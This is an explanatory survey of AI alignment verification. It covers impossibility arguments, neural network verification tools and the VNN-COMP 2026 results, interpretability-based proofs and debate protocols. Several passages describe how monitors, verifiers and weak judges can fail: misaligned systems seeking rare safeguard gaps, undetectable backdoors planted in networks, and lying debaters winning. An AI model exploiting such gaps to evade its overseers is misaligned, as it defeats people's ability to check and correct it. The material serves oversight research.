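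Checking every prompt is far from feasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols allows about 10^94 prompts of only twenty symbols. A proof of safety therefore needs to use some structure in the model to cover vast numbers of prompts at once.

The context window also limits an agent less if it can write notes to files and read them back later. With unlimited storage, such an agent could simulate any computer program, and questions about its long-run behaviour would be undecidable. Real storage and running time are finite, but this may not help much, since verifying the repeated networks of the previous section was NEXP-complete even with a step limit written in ordinary digits.

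### Rice's theorem and the step to alignment

Rice's theorem concerns programs' behaviour, not their code. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever issues a command to delete its user's files. For any program M and input w, we could write a new program that runs M on w with all output suppressed and then issues the command. The new program would issue the command exactly when M halts on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

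An AI system is aligned if it acts according to human intentions or values. Presumably some programs pass this test and others fail it, so Rice's theorem seems to apply. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) makes this argument and calls the result a semantic barrier. It argues that deciding whether a system is aligned on all inputs is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for architectures that can imitate any program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) adds Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so an AI system might be safe without anyone being able to prove it. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) also argues from Gödel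 and Turing that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave unpredictably.

These theorems are correct, but they rule out less than the titles suggest. Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right verdict on every program. It still allows proofs about individual programs, and programmers have proved many sorting programs correct for every possible list. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) base their reply on this distinction in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that nobody can judge arbitrary models, but point out that a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its computation. If its input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2^L inputs, so the question is decidable though intractable. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this either, because a complete record of the 2^L tests would be a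 proof, though one far too long to write down.

Agarwal concedes that deployed language models with fixed windows and finite precision cannot imitate every program, so only the NP-hardness applies to them. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, but answers Melo and colleagues with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. It follows that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. But a company that deploys a model needs a certificate only for the configurations it uses, and the theorem does not rule that out.

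Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AGI would rewrite itself and could end up in configurations that nobody has checked. The paper applies Rice's theorem to the property "stays safe after the next modification" and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will remain safe. It concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

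That conclusion goes too far, because the theorem again concerns all systems at once. A program might rewrite itself every day but always pass its output through a fixed final step that replaces any number above 1 with 1. Its behaviour may never settle down, yet its output will never exceed 1 as long as the program cannot rewrite the final step. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the impossibility may disappear if the system can make only approved kinds of modification, though it would then be less able to improve itself. Developers can therefore choose a guarantee over unrestricted self-modification.

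The same paper argues that supervision by other AI systems fails too. A supervisor weaker than the system it supervises will miss some violations, and an equally capable one needs its own supervisor. This argument assumes that the supervisor must certify the system's behaviour on every input. Checking one answer at a time is a smaller task, and interactive proofs show that a weak verifier can sometimes reliably check a much stronger prover's answers.

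### Worst cases and deliberate concealment

For a model with a context window, the impossibility argument reduces to worst-case hardness. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves that checking whether an AI system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, a result like the one for ReLU networks. Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare in practice, and replies that a capable system with the wrong goals would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, which would make every deployment a worst case.

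This is a good reason to demand guarantees that cover every input. But the hardness theorems also concern worst-case networks, and a system that searches for dangerous situations doesn't make its own weights harder to analyse by doing so. The argument would be stronger for a network built to resist analysis. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection reveals. Anyone who receives a finished network from an untrusted source therefore cannot rely on inspection alone, though the result doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such networks.

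Yao also claims that developers could never find a safe network, because safe networks take up zero volume in the space of all possible weights. The two-unit network from the first section is a counterexample. Its output is at most 1, and the specification allows up to 2. Even if every weight and constant changes by up to 0.1, the output stays below 1.5, so the safe settings fill a region with positive volume. Only the border between safe and unsafe settings has zero volume. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had less than a 1% probability of causing harm. That share is small, but developers don't choose weights at random.

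### Systems that come with proofs

A developer needs only one useful system with a proof of safety, so they can reject any system for which the search for a proof fails and don't need a tool that can judge every network. Agarwal describes a trilemma in which a procedure can be any two of sound, complete and fast, but not all three. For safety, completeness is the natural property to give up, because losing it only means rejecting some safe systems.

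The amount of computation verification needs depends on the tool. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square, then applied interval arithmetic. The method certified areas up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for areas of 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but the experiment shows the limits of interval arithmetic rather than a barrier to verification. The 32 hidden units correspond to 32 lines, which divide the plane into at most 529 regions, so a complete tool could settle this case by solving a few hundred linear programs.

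*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the most ambitious plan of this kind. Powerful hardware would run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking it takes little computation, and the AI system that found it doesn't need to be trusted. People have already written an operating-system kernel, seL4, with formal proofs of its properties, but this took enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do such work quickly and at scale, while humans keep control of the specification.

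Tegmark and Omohundro's plan avoids Rice's theorem, but it doesn't certify frontier models. They write that their certified programs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy for easy verification. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, which other programs would then carry out in a form that allows proofs. Their view on whether anyone can certify a large language model as it stands is therefore closer to their opponents' view than the title of their paper suggests. Gumbau Mezquita points out another limitation, which is that the system may not take safe actions whose proofs are too long. Proofs about the physical world also depend on assumptions about it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier statement of the impossibility view, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics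 might lose its relevance when physics changes.

Melo and colleagues propose a guarantee that does not require verifying the network. A separate program, the judge function, checks each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default answer. The combined system then satisfies the judge function on every input, whatever the network does, as long as the network and the judge function always finish their computations. The default answers may make the system less useful. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, defining the judge function is a greater difficulty.

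### What the proof would have to prove

Some specifications are easy to state, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They contrast this with "don't drive humanity extinct", which nobody knows how to express formally. "Aligned" is at least as hard to express. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that the word has no settled meaning that a proof could be about. It can refer to a user's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, or to human values in general, and these often conflict. Even the narrower task of removing bias requires contested choices. One well-known method removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a language model's vocabulary but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so somebody had to decide which associations were stereotypes.

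A specification based on consequences is also limited by what people know. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds to its target. This seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar mechanism. Whether the system should have helped depends on facts that nobody had at the time. Values also change, partly in response to AI systems themselves, so a certificate could become invalid even if the model stays the same.

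Yao describes the problem as a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules of good behaviour, but they would need a complete list to produce the examples that teach a model those rules. The second half of this argument is wrong, because people can recognise a dishonest answer without being able to define one, and models learn from such judgments to handle cases that no one labelled. The argument does support a weaker claim, that examples alone leave the rule uncertain in situations they don't cover. A formal proof cannot settle what the rule is in those situations, because it has to start from the rule.

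This difficulty is independent of complexity theory and would remain even if P equaled NP. It also affects the impossibility theorems, because proving that alignment is undecidable requires a precise definition of it. Großmann considers it more plausible to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process than to look for a single correct set of values. That requires agreement on what makes a process fair. Großmann's claim that alignment is "not solvable" rules out only general guarantees across open-ended conditions, and allows that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives. For instance, they might prove that an agent only ever takes actions from an approved list, but people would still have to judge whether those actions are good in a given situation.

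## The case that networks can be verified despite worst-case hardness

Developers of verification tools accept the hardness theorems but doubt that they matter much in practice. The theorems only imply that every complete tool will be slow on some networks. A tool that settles nine cases in ten before running out of time is still useful, because its proofs are valid and a network's developer can retrain or reject any network it doesn't settle. Trained networks may also have structure that makes them easier to verify than the networks built from logical formulas in the hardness proofs.

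A large network is not necessarily hard to verify. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, study two-level lattice networks, which compute several linear functions, take the minimum within various groups of them, and output the largest of these minima. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the time needed to verify such a network grows only polynomially with its number of units, even though it has many layers. The time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and some functions need far more units in this form than in an ordinary deep network. For networks without such a form, most leading tools compute bounds on the output and, when the bounds are too loose, split the problem into cases.

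### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

The network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, has a largest output of 2. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 4, because each weighted sum lies between −2 and 2 and each unit therefore outputs at most 2. This bound is too high because the first unit outputs 2 only if x2 is 1, and the second only if x2 is −1. Interval bounds take little compute, but they loosen rapidly as layers are added, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

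Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of its output is a bent line, flat up to z = 0 and rising after that. The relaxation replaces this line with a triangle that contains it. The output has to be at least 0, at least z, and at most

u(z − l)/(u − l).

This upper line joins the two ends of the graph, since it equals 0 at z = l and u at z = u. In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the upper lines of both units gives

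f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound drops from 4 to 3 because x2 cancels out. The remaining error comes from undecided units, which can be either on or off. For instance, at z = 0 the upper line allows an output of 1, although the unit outputs 0. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the unit is decided and the tool can describe it exactly.

For each unit, CROWN replaces the triangle's two lower edges with a single line whose slope is between 0 and 1. This lets it carry bounds back from the output to the inputs by multiplying matrices, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly. Its successor, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible.

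### Branch and bound

If the specification requires f to be at most 2, an upper bound of 3 neither proves nor refutes it. Branch and bound then picks an undecided unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and computes a new bound for each. It splits a case again only if the bound is still too loose.

| Case | Upper bound on f | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| First unit off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
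| First unit on | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 3 |
| First unit on, second on | 2x1 | 2 |
| First unit on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 |

The case with the first unit off needs no further work, so the tool proves the specification with three final cases instead of four. In larger networks, a good bound can let the tool skip an enormous number of on/off patterns.

The savings also don't always occur. Suppose a network adds up twenty copies of f, each with its own two inputs. The true maximum is 40, but the relaxation gives an upper bound of 60. Proving a limit of 40 requires settling all twenty copies in every final case, which takes 3^20 cases, or about 3.5 billion. Proving a limit of 60 requires no splits. The number of cases a proof needs therefore depends heavily on how far the specified limit is above the true maximum.

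### The convex relaxation barrier

Better relaxations can avoid only so much of this splitting if they relax each unit separately. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a large family of such methods shares a common limit. For a ReLU, the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, so no method in the family can give a tighter bound than using all the triangles and solving the resulting linear programs exactly. In the example above, that limit is 3.

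Salman and colleagues then measured how much the best possible relaxation would help, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They estimated the share of handwritten digit images that some small change can make a network misclassify. An attack that searches for such changes gives a lower limit on this share, and a verification method gives an upper limit. The table compares two networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. Every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

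| Training | Error on unchanged images | Found by attack | Exact method, one-hour limit | Tightest relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | at most 61.59% | at most 71.34% |
| To satisfy the fast relaxation | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | at most 17.24% | at most 18.32% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, solving the relaxation exactly closes only a small part of the gap. Training a network to satisfy the relaxation works much better, because it produces weights for which even the fast method is nearly exact. However, this training makes the network less accurate on unchanged inputs, and the loss grows with the size of the changes it is trained for. When Salman and colleagues trained the same kind of network for changes of up to 0.3, it misclassified 39% of unchanged digits.

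The barrier doesn't apply to methods that consider several units together. In the example, the two units' outputs never add up to more than 2. A tool can prove this using three cases and add it to the relaxation as a linear constraint. Doing this for each of the twenty copies proves the limit of 40 with 60 small cases instead of 3.5 billion. Current tools look for such constraints, known as cutting planes, and combine them with branch and bound. Useful cutting planes are hard to find in a network whose parts interact.

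### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared tools every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest edition, which ranked thirteen tools. Each instance has a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, and the leading ones used a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. In the main track, the average time limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to 20 minutes for the largest image classifier.

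α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation, cutting planes and branch and bound, won in 2026. It also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and in each of the four years before that. In the main track of 2026, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

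| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
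| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

In 2017, *Reluplex* sometimes needed hours on the aircraft networks. Three tools now settle all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance. Another benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks, much like the reduction that proves verification NP-hard. The formulas have up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable, and α,β-CROWN settled all 100 of them with about 100 seconds for each. Worst-case hardness concerns how solving time grows with the size of the problem, so fast answers on formulas of this size don't contradict it.

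The 94% figure doesn't estimate how often verification succeeds in general. Nearly a third of the instances come from the tiny sentence classifiers. The people who propose a benchmark also choose its instances, and some remove easy cases to make the comparison more informative. A broader test used six image classifiers trained to be certifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions, or 5%, and on 14% for the worst network. The training again reduced accuracy. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value, classified only 57% of unchanged images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 35%.

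### A large network and a small transformer

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard an instance is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of VGG-16's specifications. These allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. When only one pixel can change, the tool probably has few undecided units to handle. A successful proof for VGG-16 may therefore cover only a small fraction of the images the network might receive.

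The vision transformers are much smaller than those in ordinary use, with only two or three layers of three attention heads each. Their designers also replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60% of unchanged images correctly. The specifications allow each pixel value to change by at most 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 within 100 seconds each. Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so each product needs its own relaxation.

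A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. But the benchmark's designers had excluded almost every instance for which an attack found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may therefore not expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

### Rounding errors and unchecked proofs

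Most verification methods treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Two programs that run the same network can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different outputs. An input that violates a specification by a tiny amount in one program may satisfy it in another.

Earlier editions of the competition dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. This meant that one tool could prove the exact specification while another found a counterexample to the loosened version, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers computed the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but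 its counterexample could not be used to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, since even the standard program rounds its results.

Claimed proofs are harder to check than counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition's organisers detect a false proof mainly when another tool finds a counterexample. Eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty, including α,β-CROWN, which received one. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would remove the need to trust the tool's code, though the hardness results suggest that some of these proofs would have to be extremely long.

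### More hardware

Memory is another limit. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and the bounds need more. In June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this load over several GPUs, though they tested on only two GPUs.

Their first technique splits the weights and the calculation of bounds across the GPUs. It cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU on a network with one very wide hidden layer. In deeper networks, it has to fall back on interval arithmetic for some of the bounds. For a network with six hidden layers, this shifted the final bounds by more than 700, which left them valid but useless. The second technique stores the weights in pieces and assembles each layer only when the calculation reaches it. This leaves the bounds unchanged, and it reduced peak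 memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

During branch and bound, however, storing the weights in pieces saved almost no memory. In one test the weights took up 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes for thousands of simultaneous cases took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes instead. Even if the slopes were divided perfectly, the exponential growth would remain. In the example with twenty copies of f, tripling the number of GPUs would allow one more copy in the same time.

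### Compact proofs from understanding a network

General-purpose tools don't use information about how a particular network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply it by reverse-engineering the learned weights into an algorithm that people can understand. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such explanations to shorten proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They aimed to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. This guarantee is global, unlike robustness around one image, but it concerns average accuracy, so it allows some wrong answers.

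The simplest proof runs the model on every sequence. To shorten it, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the model operates. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and the model then copies the number that receives the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Using the model's structure, they proved that it must be right on a sequence of four different numbers if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. This removes most cases from the check. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume the worst case for the remainder.

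| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |

Understanding the model made the proof about four million times shorter while weakening the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter weakened the guarantee by a further 25 points. Among the shorter proofs, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that matched the simplified explanation more closely, so the strength of a proof can also be used to test an interpretation.

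The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices, and the dominant pattern in that product is that larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest of the product adds little error. But multiplying the matrices takes time, so a shorter proof would simplify each matrix before combining them. It would then have to allow for the four small errors reinforcing one another as badly as possible. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

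In the real model the errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but a proof has to show why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. If they are right, the problem will get worse with depth, because each layer adds errors that a proof has to combine. They suggest estimating the typical effect of these errors instead of assuming the worst, but this would give up the certainty of a proof.

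### From local robustness to language models

The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to language. They judge whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and whether a medical query carries a risk. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The list is reduced to 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies it. To define a specification, the designers generated variants of a sentence with the same meaning and took the smallest box containing their lists of numbers. The classifier has to give the right answer everywhere in the box.

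A proof of this kind covers the small classifier but not the language model in front of it. A paraphrase that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to filter the inputs to larger systems. This is realistic with current tools, but the guarantee doesn't cover what the larger system does with the inputs the filter lets through.

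Verifying the larger system directly would require far more than scaling up existing methods, and even that would be hard. A language model with 100 billion parameters is over a million times as large as the vision transformers on which the best tool still fails in more than a third of cases. It also produces its answer one symbol at a time, feeding each symbol back in as input, so bounds would have to hold across many runs of the network. And two prompts that differ by one word can call for opposite answers, so it is hard to define a small neighbourhood of inputs.

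Local robustness also checks only whether a model's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. The specification takes the correct answer for the original input from a human label, but people overseeing a capable language model often have no such label, because they are asking whether a new answer is true or new code is safe. Without one, a model that gives the same false answer to every paraphrase of a question would count as perfectly robust.

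## Debate between two models before a weak judge

Overseers of a capable model often have to reward or reject an answer without being able to tell whether it is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second model of equal ability and rewarding it for showing what is wrong with the first model's answer. A person may overlook a subtle flaw but recognise it once the second model points it out. If the objection is mistaken, the first model can point that out, and so on until the dispute is simple enough for the person to settle.

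In the basic game, two models see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the debater who gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum. Developers use the verdicts to train the models, and after training can use a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind, so they never have to list everything that matters about the two places. Similarly, a novice who can't assess a single move by a champion Go program can still count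 the score after two copies of the program have played the game to its end.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. They use complexity theory to work out what debate could achieve if both sides played perfectly.

### Moves as quantifiers

Suppose a program H that runs in polynomial time replaces the human judge. On its own, H can solve problems in P. If Alice may supply evidence x, the answer is "yes" exactly when there exists an x that H accepts, which is the definition of NP. If Bob may then reply with some y, Alice can force a win exactly when there exists an x such that H accepts for all y. Bob's move corresponds to "for all" because a perfect opponent would find any reply that makes H reject. Each further pair of moves adds another "there exists"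 and another "for all".

For example, let x, y and z each be 0 or 1. Alice claims that there is an x such that for every y there is a z with two properties: at least one of x and y is 1, and y differs from z. Alice chooses x, then Bob chooses y, then Alice chooses z. Alice wins if both properties hold.

| x (Alice) | y (Bob) | Winner if z = 0 | Winner if z = 1 | Winner if Alice picks the best z |
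|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | Alice | Bob | Alice |
| 1 | 0 | Bob | Alice | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | Alice | Bob | Alice |

Alice should open with x = 1, because some z then wins against either reply, so the claim is true. The judge checks the two properties only for the values that the debaters reached, such as (1, 0, 1), and doesn't need the table. Those values form one of the eight leaves of the game tree. The judge would still check only one leaf in a debate with 300 such moves, which has about 2 × 10^90 leaves.

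A single game is reliable evidence only if both sides play well. If Alice opens with x = 0 and Bob replies with y = 1, Alice wins with an opening that should have lost.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over a polynomial number of moves, gives the right answer. They rely on a textbook theorem that any such problem can be written as a chain of alternating quantifiers. The proof of that theorem repeatedly halves a long computation.

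A machine with S bits of memory has about 2^S possible states, so it either stops within about 2^S steps or repeats itself forever. Suppose Alice claims that the machine gets from state a to state b in T steps. She has to name the state m that it reaches halfway. If her claim is true, there exists an m for which both halves, from a to m and from m to b, are true, but if it is false, at least one half is false whatever m she names. Bob picks a half to dispute, and the debaters halve it again. After about log₂ T rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Since T is at most about 2^S, this takes at most about S rounds.

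Debates of polynomial length can't decide problems outside PSPACE, because a machine could find the winner by trying every line of play in turn, using only enough memory for the current one.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count prime numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides the count |
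|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime |

Bob disputes 15. The judge checks that each division adds up, finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. A debate about all numbers of up to 100 binary digits takes 100 rounds, while testing every number would take about 10^30 tests.

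### Human judgment at the leaves

The argument still works if some steps of the computation are questions to a person. The debaters halve the computation as before, and if the disputed step is a question, such as whether a study has a clear flaw, the judge asks a person. Nobody needs to know how the person reaches the answer. The theorem therefore relativises, unlike IP = PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this property as essential in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, because developers can collect people's judgments but have no code that produces them.

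Irving and colleagues also tested the game on a small scale, using images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Their judge was a network that correctly identified 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each to the judge. The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% when the pixels were random and 85.2% when the debaters chose them. If the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

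Both debaters were search programs that could query the judge freely, and neither could misreport a pixel. The experiment therefore shows that competition can select informative evidence, but it doesn't test whether people can follow an argument.

### Cross-examination

A claim may depend on an object too large for anyone to write down. For example, the graph in the three-colouring problem from the first section can have 2^100 points. If Alice says "yes" and makes up colours when asked, she can base each answer on Bob's earlier questions and avoid a contradiction for a while.

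Cross-examination, which was added to debate in 2020, removes this freedom. Bob can question several copies of Alice, none of which knows what the others were asked. If no valid colouring exists and every copy answers from the same fixed colouring, some pair of joined points has the same colour, and Bob can reveal it by asking one copy about each point. If the copies don't keep to a fixed colouring, Bob can ask several of them about the same point until two give different answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that cross-examination extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. With language models, developers can approximate cross-examination by deleting the earlier messages from the model's context before asking the question.

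### Doubly-efficient debate

These theorems put no limit on the debaters' computing power. To expose a false count of the primes, Bob has to know which half of the range was miscounted, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10^15 steps for n = 100. No realistic model could play the honest side on harder problems in PSPACE.

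Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also require that a protocol let whichever side is honest win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must do far less work than the debaters and ask people only a few questions, ideally a fixed number however long the task is. As in an interactive proof, the honest side only has to win with a probability above one half.

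One example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher specifies a procedure: search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three steps.

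1. Alice carries out the procedure and records every step. Where a step calls for human judgment, Alice predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob carries out the procedure too, compares the results with Alice's record, and names a step that Alice got wrong.
3. The judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on. If the step is mechanical, the judge repeats it, and if it calls for judgment, the judge asks a person.

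If Alice's record is correct, every step Bob might name passes the check. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by following the procedure. An opponent with unlimited computing power gains nothing, because it can't make a correct step fail or hide an incorrect one. For a procedure with a million steps, each debater does about a million steps of work, and the judge asks a human at most one question.

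People don't always agree, so the full protocol works with probabilities. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes", such as 0.75 for the claim that a certain study is clearly flawed. Alice and Bob then draw the answer together. Each names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If Alice names 0.62 and Bob 0.71, the result is 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the recorded answer is "yes". Neither side can bias the draw, because the result is random as long as one of them picks their number at random. If Bob thinks 0.75 is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks many people about that study. Alice wins if the share of "yes" answers is close enough to 0.75.

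The judge has to ask a very large number of people. The number depends on K, which limits how much the final result can shift when all the probabilities shift slightly, and it doesn't otherwise grow with the length of the procedure. For K = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the judge has to detect errors of a fraction of a percentage point. A tighter analysis might reduce this, but the number grows with the square of K. For some procedures K is as large as the number of steps, and the protocol then saves no human labour.

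Doubly-efficient debate also covers fewer problems than the 2018 game, because it applies only to work that people could check by reading the complete record, however long that took. Alice may devise the plan as well as carry it out, but she must then justify it in steps that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that have no record of manageable length.

### How many bits the judge must read

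*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits the judge can read, from the input and the transcript together, and still reach the right verdict in every case.

Suppose the problem can be solved by a circuit of s gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't match its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log(s) bits, and Alice's values for its output and two inputs, for a total of log(s) + 3 bits. If the circuit has 1,048,576 gates, Alice writes that many bits and the judge reads 23.

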